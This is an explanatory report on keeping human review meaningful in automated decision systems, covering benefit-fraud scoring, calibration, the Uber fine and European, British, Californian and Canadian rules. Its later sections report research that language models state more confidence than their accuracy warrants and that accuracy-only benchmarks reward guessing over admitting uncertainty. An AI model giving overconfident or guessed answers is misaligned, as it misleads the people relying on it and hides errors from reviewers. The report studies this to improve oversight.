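# Keeping human review real and making overconfidence costly in automated decision systems

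## How a score becomes a decision

An automated decision system is software that makes or helps make decisions about people or cases. Benefits offices use such systems to pick claims to check, lenders to grade applicants, employers to filter CVs, hospitals to rank patients by risk, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will return for trial. The output is usually simple. According to a California Legislature bill analysis, the state's legal definition covers statistical or machine-learning software that issues a score, classification or recommendation and assists or replaces human discretion.

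The word "assists" is broad. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a decision counts as partly automated when an officer sees a machine's score along the way, even if the officer makes the final call. Software that applies fixed rules also counts if the rules replace judgment, but a plain check that an applicant is over 18 does not.

### From data to appeal

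A British scheme for Housing Benefit, a payment towards rent, has all the usual steps. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a model over existing claims. The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) reports that the model's inputs include age, gender, number of children and type of tenancy. The model produces a score, which is a number, rank or class that a system assigns to a case. DWP's *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative re-launch* (2020) explains that this score is the probability that a claimant's circumstances have changed.

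The next step is a threshold, the score at which the agency starts to treat a case differently. Runnymede Borough Council's *Housing benefit accuracy* describes a national list of the 400,000 highest-scoring cases, from which the council picks its own highest-scoring cases. A council officer then asks the claimant for evidence and may recalculate the award. This is human review, in which a person who can change the outcome examines the case before or after the decision. A claimant who thinks the officer got it wrong can appeal.

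The decision has to settle more than the score predicts. The score predicts a change of circumstances, which need not involve fraud or even an overpayment. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) separates four things that people tend to treat as one: prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. For a rent claim, these would be "this person's income has probably changed", "review the claim", "cut the award" and the smaller payment. Each can go wrong on its own. A prediction can be inaccurate, a recommendation can rest on bad grounds, a decision can be made without thought, and an execution can be impossible to undo.

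Bad data can make a decision wrong before any score is calculated. Britain's tax authority wrongly stopped paying child benefit to 23,000 families because its data falsely showed that they had emigrated, according to Morning Star's *HMRC scheme that wrongly cut child benefits did not ‘adequately consider’ impact*, which reports the state auditor's findings. The authority, short of experienced staff, had dropped a check against payroll records.

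### An invented agency

A hypothetical benefits agency decides 10,000 claims a month, of which 400 are invalid because of fraud or honest mistakes. (*Social Security Benefits* (2026), a written answer in the UK Parliament, puts British benefit fraud alone at 2.2%.) For each claim, the agency's system gives an answer, pay or refuse, and a confidence that the answer is right. If the confidence is at least 95%, the answer takes effect. Otherwise, the system defers the claim, which means a person decides it. The system defers about 2,000 claims a month.

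A review costs 50 euros and takes 12 minutes. A wrong decision costs 1,000 euros, whether the agency pays an invalid claim or refuses a valid one.

On these figures, reviewing every claim, the most obvious safeguard, would cost more than reviewing none, even if reviewers never made a mistake. Reviewing all 10,000 claims would take 2,000 hours and cost 500,000 euros, while paying every claim unread would lead to 400 errors costing 400,000 euros. Reviewing only the 2,000 deferred claims takes 400 hours, or roughly three full-time staff, and costs 100,000 euros.

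Deferral differs slightly from abstention. A system abstains whenever it declines to answer, even if no person then takes the case and the claimant is left waiting.

Because invalid claims are rare, even a model that selects much better than chance can pick mostly valid ones. The National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* reports that one DWP model was about three times as effective as random selection at finding fraud risk. At the invented agency, random selection would find 4 invalid claims in every 100 selected. A model three times as effective would find 12, and the other 88 claims would be valid.

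### Where the person stands

"A human is involved" can describe at least four different jobs. One is approving each case, which Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call a gate because no decision comes out until the person acts. They contrast it with a switch, a person who can stop or change a process that otherwise runs by itself. A gate guarantees that somebody was there but not that they thought about the case, and Baum and Laux do not consider someone who clicks "approve" on everything an overseer.

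A second person sees only the cases the system defers. At the invented agency, this person must decide 2,000 claims and has no part in the other 8,000, so the review depends on the system flagging the right claims as uncertain. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU institutions' privacy regulator, lists among common false assumptions the belief that systems will hand over unusual cases. Many systems cannot detect when a case is beyond their limits. Even one that detects high uncertainty may decide the case anyway if nobody has built a way to pass it to a person.

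Someone else hears appeals, and sees a very lopsided sample of decisions. People appeal against refusals, but hardly anyone appeals against a payment they should not have received, and many people with a good case never appeal.

The person in the last position watches totals, such as error rates, refusals by group and drift from month to month. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, call this systemic oversight and distinguish it from real-time oversight of single outputs. At the US veterans' benefits agency, outside auditors have done this work. For the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims*, they reviewed a year of automated decisions and questioned about $2.7 million in costs. Such oversight usually comes too late to help the individual claimant, but overconfidence shows up only in totals. One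 wrong decision made with 90% confidence doesn't show that a system is overconfident, since one in ten such decisions should be wrong.

Much of the literature uses the labels in the loop, on the loop and over the loop. Darapaneni and colleagues use these to mean, respectively, approving each decision, monitoring and stepping in on exceptions, and setting objectives while reviewing aggregates. The labels leave out how much the person can do. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a route planner, which can offer the driver one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or work out the journey with the driver step by step. A benefits reviewer whose screen has only "confirm" and "stop" has the same limited choice as the driver who is offered one route.

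### Calibration, and the hard cases

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and results: of the cases given 80%, about 80% turn out as predicted. Overconfidence is stated confidence higher than the rate at which the system is right. To check, sort the cases by stated confidence and count. Here is one month at the invented agency, before any human review:

| Stated confidence | Claims | Right, if calibrated | Actually right | Actual rate |
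|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 8,000 | 7,920 | 7,960 | 99.5% |
| 90% | 1,400 | 1,260 | 1,260 | 90% |
| 80% | 400 | 320 | 280 | 70% |
| 70% | 200 | 140 | 100 | 50% |
| All claims | 10,000 | 9,640 | 9,600 | 96% |

Overall, the system's average confidence is 96.4%, and it is right 96% of the time. On the 600 hardest claims, its average confidence is about 77%, but it is right only 63% of the time. On the hardest 200, it is no more accurate than a coin flip. The overall averages barely show this overconfidence because those 600 claims are only 6% of the total, and slight underconfidence on the easy claims offsets part of the gap.

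Paying every claim unread would also score 96%, so that figure alone doesn't show that the system is useful. Suppose half of the system's 400 errors are payments of invalid claims and half are refusals of valid ones. Then it refuses 400 claims in total, half of them wrongly. The system is worth having because it defers most of the claims it would get wrong. Of the 400 errors, 360 are among the 2,000 deferred claims. If reviewers caught all 360, which is a generous assumption, 40 errors would remain, and the month would cost 140,000 euros in reviews and errors instead of 400,000.

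If the system reported 96% confidence instead of 70% on the 200 hardest claims and gave the same answers, its accuracy would still be 96%. But those claims would now clear the 95% threshold, so no reviewer would see them, and 100 more errors would go through. The agency would save 10,000 euros on reviews but cause 100,000 euros of additional harm.

Real systems show this pattern, at least among language models. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 and found that their confidence averaged 88% while their accuracy averaged 79%. The gap depended heavily on difficulty. In one task, the models guessed the age at which a person would die and estimated the chance that the guess fell within a set margin. With the narrowest margin, they estimated 34.2% when the true chance was 9.6%. With a 20-year margin, they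 estimated 80.5% when the true chance was 92%. The researchers suggest that confidence changes less than accuracy as difficulty changes, which makes the models overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones.

A model can also be overconfident in only one type of case. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that was generally too cautious. In most conditions it was right every time, though its stated confidence was only 75% to 85%. The exception was moderate Alzheimer-type disease with conflicting information, where features of depression suggested a competing diagnosis and the model was right 44.4% of the time with 72.8% confidence. That condition had only nine trials, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but an average over all conditions would have concealed the overconfidence.

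A badly calibrated score can still be useful for ranking cases. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had a recent OpenAI model pick open mathematical conjectures and forecast its chance of solving each one. Across 87 valid problems, its forecasts averaged 61.7%, but it solved nine (10.3%). It still did better on problems it rated higher, solving three of the eight it rated at 80% to 89% and two of the 42 it rated at 50% to 59%. Open conjectures are exceptionally hard, so we should not expect so large a gap on benefit claims, but the same problem can arise there. An agency with such scores could still choose which claims to review first, but it could not tell how many errors remained in the claims it did not review. Getting forecasters to state their probabilities honestly takes other tools, such as proper scoring rules, which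 grade forecasts so that forecasters get the best expected grade by reporting the probability they actually believe.

### Three ways the chain fails

Sometimes the score alone determines the outcome. In 2013 Michigan automated its review of unemployment claims with a system called MiDAS. Within two years the state had charged more than 40,000 people with misrepresentation and was demanding roughly five times what it had paid them, according to Route Fifty's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). A review of 22,000 cases found that 93% were wrong. A score can also determine the outcome when a person is formally in charge, which is why the EU's top court has held that a credit score can itself be the decision when it plays a decisive role in what the lender does.

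In other places, a reviewer exists but approves without checking. Part of the cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which experimenters have found even in trained radiologists. Employers often contribute too. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were formally responsible for validating automated debt notices to welfare recipients. According to the EDPS, many processed the notices without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume. In Poland, job centre advisers could override the software that sorted unemployed people into support categories, meaning they could make a decision that departed from its output. But they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

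The invented agency would be tempted to shorten its reviews. Cutting each one from 12 minutes to two would reduce the total from 400 hours to 67, and the agency would still have 2,000 signatures on file. When something goes wrong, the signature makes it easy to blame the reviewer. Chiodo and colleagues warn against this scapegoating. Only one of the five groups of failure in their taxonomy lies in the person. The others lie in the machine, the workflow, the human-machine interface and outside pressure.

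Finally, there may be no penalty for overconfidence. The DWP justified its Housing Benefit scheme with a pilot in which 64% of high-risk reviews led to a change in entitlement. Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) compares that figure with the roughly one in three reviews that led to a change once the scheme was running. The Guardian gives yearly rates of 37%, 34% and 37%. The rate may have fallen partly because the national scheme reviewed claims further down the risk ranking than the pilot did. Either way, more than 200,000 people went through a review they did not need. The department had little financial reason to mind, because each pound it spent on reviews in 2021–22 still brought back £2.71.

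The invented agency has a more severe version of the same problem. A wrong refusal costs 1,000 euros, but the claimant bears most of that, perhaps as missed rent. The agency keeps the money it should have paid, so its accounts will show the mistake as a saving unless an appeal, a fine or a contract makes it bear the loss.

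## Choosing which decisions need a person

At 50 euros a review, the invented agency cannot afford to have a person decide every claim, so someone has to choose which decisions need a person. Legislators have mostly chosen based on how much a decision affects someone's life. That is a sensible place to start, but involving a person may not improve even a very important decision, because that depends on what the person is there to do.

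### What the person is for

The most common reason for requiring a person is to catch the system's errors. This works only where the person is right more often than the system. The system makes 40 errors on the agency's 8,000 high-confidence claims. If reviewers replaced its answers with their own and were right 97% of the time, a very good record for 12 minutes' work per claim, they would make 240 errors.

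People are not generally better at this sort of prediction either. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a model on New York bail cases and simulated using its risk predictions, instead of judges' decisions, to determine who went free. They estimated that crime could fall by up to 24.7% with no more people in jail, or jailing by up to 41.9% with no more crime. The policy was only simulated, and judges may care about things the model leaves out, but the estimated improvements are large.

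A better reason to involve a person is that people can find out what the data omit. A claimant may have a good explanation that doesn't fit any field on the form. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. According to WageIndicator's summary of the case, *April 2023*, Uber had no personal contact with the drivers and never heard their side. A reviewer who saw only the model's inputs would not have fixed that. Somebody has to talk to the person affected, preferably before the decision takes effect.

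Accountability is a good reason to put someone in charge of the system, but a rather poor reason to have someone review every case. A named officer gives a tribunal someone to question about a refusal, since it can't question a model. But that officer may just be a scapegoat, and the law can hold an agency liable for a decision whether or not any officer read the file.

The argument from dignity doesn't depend on accuracy. *Dutch Data Protection Authority Fines Uber €825 Million for Fully Automated Deactivation* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026) quotes the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, as saying that a computer should not make decisions with major consequences on its own. On this view, someone who is about to lose a job or a home is owed another person's attention, even if the machine is never wrong. But two minutes with a tired officer may not be much attention, and some claimants would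 rather disclose an illness or a debt to a form than to a stranger.

### Huq's alternative

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, examined arguments like these in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) and concluded that none supports a general right. Machines are more accurate than people at some tasks and less accurate at others, so accuracy can't justify a blanket rule. People can take part in a machine's decision, for example by correcting the data, while many human officials offer neither a real hearing nor honest reasons. The complaint that a machine treats someone as a member of a group applies to officials too, since they also generalise from past cases. Huq also thinks that wider harms to society don't justify a general right.

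Huq would instead limit automation to tasks that prediction can technically handle. For those tasks, people would have an enforceable right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". This standard covers due process, privacy and equality as well as the match between confidence and results.

This is a persuasive argument against reviewing everything, but a much less persuasive one for replacing the review of individual cases, because calibration describes groups of decisions. The invented agency's 90% band is perfectly calibrated, yet the system gets 140 of those claims wrong. If the right covered only calibration, those claimants would have no grounds for complaint. Calibration can also be far too easy to achieve, since an agency could pay every claim unread and state 96% confidence each time. Huq's wider standard could rule that out, but it includes due process, which would probably bring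 back some kind of hearing.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green raises a different objection to requiring a person. Green surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies require. Green also argued that promising this oversight makes systems that governments shouldn't be using seem legitimate. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its form of oversight works.

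Both critics are right that adding a person does not fix automated decisions in general, but the reasons for adding one are much stronger for some decisions than for others. A claimant who is refused money may need a hearing and treatment that respects their dignity, which matter little when the claim is granted.

The error argument can lead to the same conclusion. Suppose the system refuses 100 of the agency's 8,000 high-confidence claims, and half of the 40 errors in this group are wrong refusals. Then 20 of the 100 refusals are wrong, even though the system assigned them 99% confidence. A calibration table would not show this problem, because the band as a whole is right 99.5% of the time. Reviewing the 100 refusals would take 20 hours, cost 5,000 euros and prevent up to 20,000 euros of harm. Reviewing the 7,900 payments would cost 395,000 euros and prevent up to the same amount of harm.

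### The European ban

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's top court treats this as a ban, so it applies even if the person doesn't object.

The ban has three exceptions. An organisation may automate the decision if that is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards. Tighter conditions apply to health data and other sensitive data.

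Only the legal exception is much use to a benefits agency, because the agency has no contract with claimants, and people who need help with the rent are hardly free to refuse consent. The agency therefore needs a statute such as Germany's social code, which allows an authority to issue a benefits decision entirely by machine unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case.

The rule on "solely" automated decisions can apply to simple technology. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* mentions a Berlin ruling of August 2026 against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before it would visit a site. The company's mistake was making the visit depend on the score. The obvious way to avoid the rule is to add a person, since a decision that a person really makes is not "solely" automated. The EU Court of Justice limited that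 option in its SCHUFA judgment on credit scores, but whether the rule applies still depends largely on what the person does.

### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824.99 million euros, mainly for breaking this ban. According to *Automated decisions* (2026) by the CNIL, the French privacy regulator, the case began in 2020, when a human rights association, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained to the CNIL on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority took the lead because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

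From 2018 to 2022, Uber's software tracked how drivers behaved and how passengers rated them. According to Sterling in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, it flagged behavior such as taking needless detours to raise the fare or accepting trips without intending to complete them as possible fraud. The software temporarily deactivated the accounts of drivers it flagged, which meant they could not earn through Uber. It also deactivated drivers with low ratings, and the authority says some of those deactivations were permanent.

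The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* lists two breaches. Uber made fully automated decisions, contrary to Article 22, and it didn't tell drivers enough about them, contrary to Article 13. Uber has since ended both breaches.

Uber calls the fine disproportionate and says its policies include human reviews and a way for drivers to dispute suspensions. Sterling reports that Uber also says suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that none became permanent without human review, and that the company never automated permanent deactivation. Uber says it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

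Some of this is compatible with the authority's findings. On fraud, the authority objected to the temporary suspensions. Even if a person reviewed the case before a permanent suspension, software had already stopped the driver's income. The real factual dispute is over permanent deactivation for low ratings. The figure of 126 covers only one year and one ground, so it doesn't show how many drivers lost work over the whole period.

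Precedent also poses a problem for Uber's reference to human reviews. In the 2023 case, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber had not shown that its staff played much more than a symbolic part in the fraud deactivations. The new decision goes further, as the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in the decisions it examined, according to the CNIL.

European regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover. Uber's turnover was about 44.5 billion euros in 2025, so the maximum was roughly 1.78 billion, and the actual fine of nearly 825 million was 46% of that. At the invented agency's price of 50 euros per review, the fine would have paid for about 16.5 million reviews. It is unclear how the authority weighed the two breaches. Kaamel's *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations*, a company's commentary written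 when the fine was announced, could be based only on the authority's public summary.

Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. Large privacy fines are often reduced or annulled at this stage. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis that found almost 40% of the 7.1 billion euros in announced GDPR fines had been annulled or were under challenge. For now, the safest lesson is that an organisation can't assume a later review will make an automatic suspension lawful, because the authority treated a temporary suspension as a significant decision in its own right.

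### What the Digital Omnibus would change

Article 22 may soon become looser. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that amends many EU digital laws. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes its two proposals, one mostly on data and privacy and one on AI. The AI proposal became law in July 2026, but the data proposal, which contains the changes to Article 22, has not.

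The Commission wanted to turn Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. Its text also made clear that an organisation may automate a decision even if a person could have taken it. The national governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, were unenthusiastic, and by March 2026 their first draft appeared to have dropped the restructuring. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

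The Council's later drafts kept the ban but loosened one exception. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an April note, explains the change, which is in recital 38, part of the law's explanatory introduction. A company could show that automation is necessary for a contract without showing that only a machine could take the decision. At present, a lender with capable underwriters may struggle to claim necessity. Under the new wording, it could automate the decision, and a customer who wanted a person would have to ask for one afterwards. The change would not help a benefits agency, which has no contract to rely on.

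The Council of the EU's June note, *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), reports no further changes to the article or the recital. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Its main points concern the definition of personal data, AI training, cookies and the reporting of security incidents (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Talks with the European Parliament can start only when Parliament has its own position, which is due in February according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). The old Article 22 therefore still applies in full as of December 2026.

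### Britain's permission

Britain inherited the European ban but has largely lifted it. Since 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR have let organisations automate significant decisions if they tell people about the decision and let them respond to it, obtain human intervention and contest it. Much therefore depends on people knowing they have these rights. According to PPC Land, a survey by the Dutch authority found that nearly two in five Dutch residents didn't know they had a right to human intervention, and there is no obvious reason to expect Britons to be better informed.

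A stricter rule remains for sensitive data, such as health information. An organisation can use such data in an automated decision only with the person's explicit consent, or where a contract or law supports the decision and a substantial public interest condition also applies. So a British agency has more freedom to automate a plain rent claim than a disability claim based on medical evidence.

*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), from the ICO, Britain's privacy regulator, gives the most detailed account of which decisions need a person. The version of 31 March 2026 is a draft, so its details could change. Under the draft, the new articles apply when a system makes a significant decision about a person without meaningful human involvement.

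For involvement to be meaningful, the ICO expects the reviewer to do all of the following:

- assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
- have the ability to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take the relevant data and factors into account

The reviewer must do this for every decision. Spot checks aren't enough, because the decisions nobody checks remain fully automated. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as involvement. The review also has to come before the organisation applies the decision to the person. In one of the examples, a bank sets credit limits automatically and has a person look only if a customer complains. The ICO treats those decisions as fully automated.

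At the invented agency, having staff decide the 2,000 deferred claims therefore does not change the legal status of the other 8,000, and the agency would need to provide the British safeguards for all 8,000.

The draft also has a gap that an organisation might try to exploit. The ICO says that a system isn't making its own decision when it applies a simple rule that a person has set, as when a shop's software rejects a type of payment card. A company could try to describe "deactivate every driver rated below 4.5" as such a rule. That argument should fail because a rating is an evaluation of the driver, while a card type doesn't evaluate anyone, but there will be harder cases in between. Canada's government is stricter, since it also counts fixed rules as automated decision-making when they replace an official's judgment.

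Ministers can move the boundary too. Article 22D lets them specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

### California's three-part test

California's privacy regulations have a similar structure but a narrower reach. They apply to businesses of a certain size, and only to decisions about finance and lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. From 1 January 2027, a business that automates such a decision must give notice beforehand, explain the decision on request, and in many cases let people opt out. It does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision.

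None of this applies if a person is sufficiently involved, which the regulations define by three conditions. The person must know how to interpret and use the system's output, must consider it alongside everything else that bears on the case, and must have the power to decide the matter or alter the outcome. These conditions are clearer than the word "solely" in Europe's Article 22. An auditor could use training records to help check the first and job descriptions to help check the third. The second is much harder to check, because the log may look the same whether a reviewer read the file or only opened it.

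SB 947, a California bill from 2026, as introduced, bars employers from disciplining or dismissing workers based solely on an automated system's output and requires a person to look for independent support for that output. The governor had vetoed a related bill, SB 7, in October 2025, partly because its notice requirements would have applied to harmless tools.

The requirement for independent support matters because a manager can have the authority to overrule the system and still have nothing to go on except its score. Other evidence, such as a supervisor's assessment or the work itself, gives the manager a basis for disagreeing with the system.

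### Canada's levels and the AI Act

Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making sorts each project into one of four impact levels, from minor and brief effects to severe and irreversible ones. The system may decide without direct human involvement at levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV. A department can't meet this requirement by having someone approve the output unread, because the directive also expects people to review the system's recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness.

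The weak point is that departments grade their own projects, using a questionnaire. The tool turns their answers into a percentage, and level III starts just above 50%. If a department reports enough measures to reduce the risk, the tool takes 15% off the score. A project that scored 55% would then drop to level II, where no person has to make the final decision. The measures may well be worthwhile, but better documentation or consultation doesn't replace a reviewer for someone whose benefit has stopped. Departments do have to publish the results, so outsiders can at least challenge them.

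The EU's AI Act lists uses that make an AI system high-risk, including assessing creditworthiness, filtering job applicants and helping public authorities grant, reduce or withdraw benefits. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

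Article 14 does not generally require anyone to look at a given case. In Baum and Laux's terms, it requires a switch, whereas Canada's upper levels require a gate. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. An organisation can argue that its system only does preparatory work and is therefore not high-risk, but the Act does not allow this argument for systems that profile people.

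These duties have also been delayed. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses. The AI half of the Digital Omnibus, now Regulation 2026/1744, moved them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The Commission had wanted to tie the start to the completion of technical standards, but according to Rijo, Parliament insisted on fixed dates.

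| Rule | Trigger | What it requires | Likeliest way to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Significant decision, fully automated | A contract, law or consent that permits it | Add a token reviewer |
| UK Articles 22A–22D | Significant decision, fully automated | Information, a chance to respond, and a person on request | Add a token reviewer, or call the system a fixed rule |
| California privacy rules | Decision on a closed list, without enough human involvement | Notice, explanation, and an opt-out or appeal | Claim that a reviewer meets the three conditions |
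| SB 947, as introduced | Discipline or dismissal | Independent support, found by a person | Collect supporting evidence only after deciding |
| Canada's directive | Impact level of the project | A human final decision at levels III and IV | Grade the project at level II |
| AI Act Article 14 | Use on the high-risk list | A system that people can oversee | Call the system preparatory |

Under the GDPR, the British articles and California's privacy rules, an organisation can avoid the special rules on automated decisions by involving a person. If it adds a token reviewer and nobody challenges this, the claimant gets no real review and also loses the rights that come with a fully automated decision, such as the right to demand human intervention. Canada's directive avoids this problem because its duty to involve a person depends on the stakes of the decision, whether or not someone is already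 involved.

### Five decisions at the benefits agency

To see how much the choice of rule matters, suppose that each of these laws applied to the invented agency. (California's privacy rules actually wouldn't, because a public agency is not a business.) The agency automatically pays some claims and refuses others. When its software flags possible fraud, the agency automatically suspends payments until an officer can check the case. Officers decide the deferred claims after a 12-minute review. The agency also dismisses a caseworker whom its software rates as unproductive, and a manager signs the letter.

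| Decision | GDPR | UK | California | Canada | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic payment | Needs a statute | Allowed with safeguards | Not on the list | Allowed, level I or II | High-risk |
| Automatic refusal | Needs a statute | Allowed with safeguards | Not on the list | Depends on the level | High-risk |
| Automatic suspension | Needs a statute | Allowed with safeguards | Not on the list | Probably level III, so a person decides | High-risk |
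| Refusal after an officer's review | Outside the ban if the review is real | Outside the rules if the review is real | Not on the list | Allowed at any level | High-risk |
| Dismissal signed by a manager | Outside the ban if the manager really decides | Outside the rules if the manager really decides | Depends on the three conditions; SB 947 wants independent support | Allowed if the manager really decides | High-risk |

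The Canadian column is partly guesswork, because a department would grade the whole project rather than each decision. Suspension probably belongs at level III because its effects are hard to undo. A tenant who misses two months' rent may be evicted before an officer opens the file, and paying the arrears later won't get the flat back. Suspension is also the decision that most resembles what Uber did.

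The dismissal depends on facts that the signature can't show. In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee for lateness, and the personnel manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The ICO accepts this as meaningful involvement. But lateness is easy to verify, whereas a manager who has only a productivity rating can confirm little more than that it is low. The bill's demand for independent support would make a difference in such a case.

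The ICO counts approving a benefit as a significant decision, just like refusing one, and the GDPR's wording also covers both. Without a statute allowing automated payments, a European agency would therefore need a person to review every payment, which costs far more than it saves. None of the laws in the table simply requires human review of refusals and suspensions while leaving payments automated, although the agency's own figures support reviewing refusals and automating payments. Where a statute allows automated payments, the agency can adopt such a policy itself.

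## Getting honest confidence from the system

The invented agency's reviewers see only the claims on which the system reports low confidence. How developers and buyers grade the system strongly affects whether those are the claims it is likely to get wrong. They usually count right answers, which gives guessing an advantage over an honest "don't know". Proper scoring rules and penalties for wrong answers can remove that advantage.

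### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Suppose the agency tests two systems on 100 claims. Both get 70 easy claims right, and neither can do better than a coin flip on the other 30. One system answers everything and gets 85 right. The other defers the 30 hard claims and gets 70 right. The first system has higher accuracy, which is the share of all cases that a system gets right. But its 15 errors would cost 15,000 euros, while reviewing the 30 deferred claims would cost 1,500 euros.

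*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that abstaining is never the best response on a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. However unsure the test-taker is, only a guess has any chance of earning the point.

Kalai and colleagues offer a partial explanation for hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models produce. A language model first learns to predict text. Even if that text contained no errors, the model would still get some facts wrong, because some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, their theory predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" instead, but developers compare their models on benchmarks that mostly discourage this. Kalai and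 colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary by the company where three of the four researchers worked, compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last two columns below show the score if each wrong answer costs 1 or 3 points:

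| Model | Abstained | Right | Wrong | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% | −4 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% | −51 | −201 |

On accuracy, o4-mini is slightly better, though it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. With any real penalty for errors it is far worse. (Neither model does well, since abstaining on every question would score zero.)

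The newer model, GPT-5-mini, had scored lower than o4-mini because it abstained more often. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* by telling both models to make their best guess. GPT-5-mini's abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5%, and its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, a little above o4-mini's 20.2%.

The proof is sound, but it covers only the incentive. How far benchmarks cause hallucinations depends on how closely developers follow them, which these experiments did not measure. The incentive alone is enough to worry a buyer, because an agency that picks the supplier with the highest accuracy, or the one that automates the most claims, is running the same kind of test.

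### Scores under which honesty pays

A better score takes the stated confidence into account. The best known is the Brier score, (q − a)², where q is the stated confidence and a is 1 if the answer turns out right and 0 if it turns out wrong. Lower scores are better.

Take a system that is right 80% of the time but reports 99% confidence. Its expected loss is 0.8 × 0.01² + 0.2 × 0.99², or 0.196. If it reported 80%, the expected loss would be 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8², or 0.160. Honesty wins here, and a little algebra shows that it always does. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected loss is

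p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The term p(1 − p) depends only on how uncertain the case is, so the system can't change it by reporting a different number. The term (q − p)² is the penalty for misstating confidence, and it is zero only when q equals p. This makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule.

The logarithmic score is also proper. Its loss is −ln(q) for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. It differs from the Brier score mainly in how it treats near-certainty. The table shows the expected losses of the system that is right 80% of the time, along with those from a tempting alternative, the plain gap between q and a without the square:

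| Reported confidence | Brier | Logarithmic | Plain gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.160 | 0.500 | 0.320 |
| 90% | 0.170 | 0.545 | 0.260 |
| 99% | 0.196 | 0.929 | 0.206 |
| 100% | 0.200 | infinite | 0.200 |

Scoring a system by the plain gap between its stated confidence and the outcome rewards exaggeration, because the loss is lowest when it states 100%. The flaw is easy to miss, so a buyer who invents a scoring formula should check for it.

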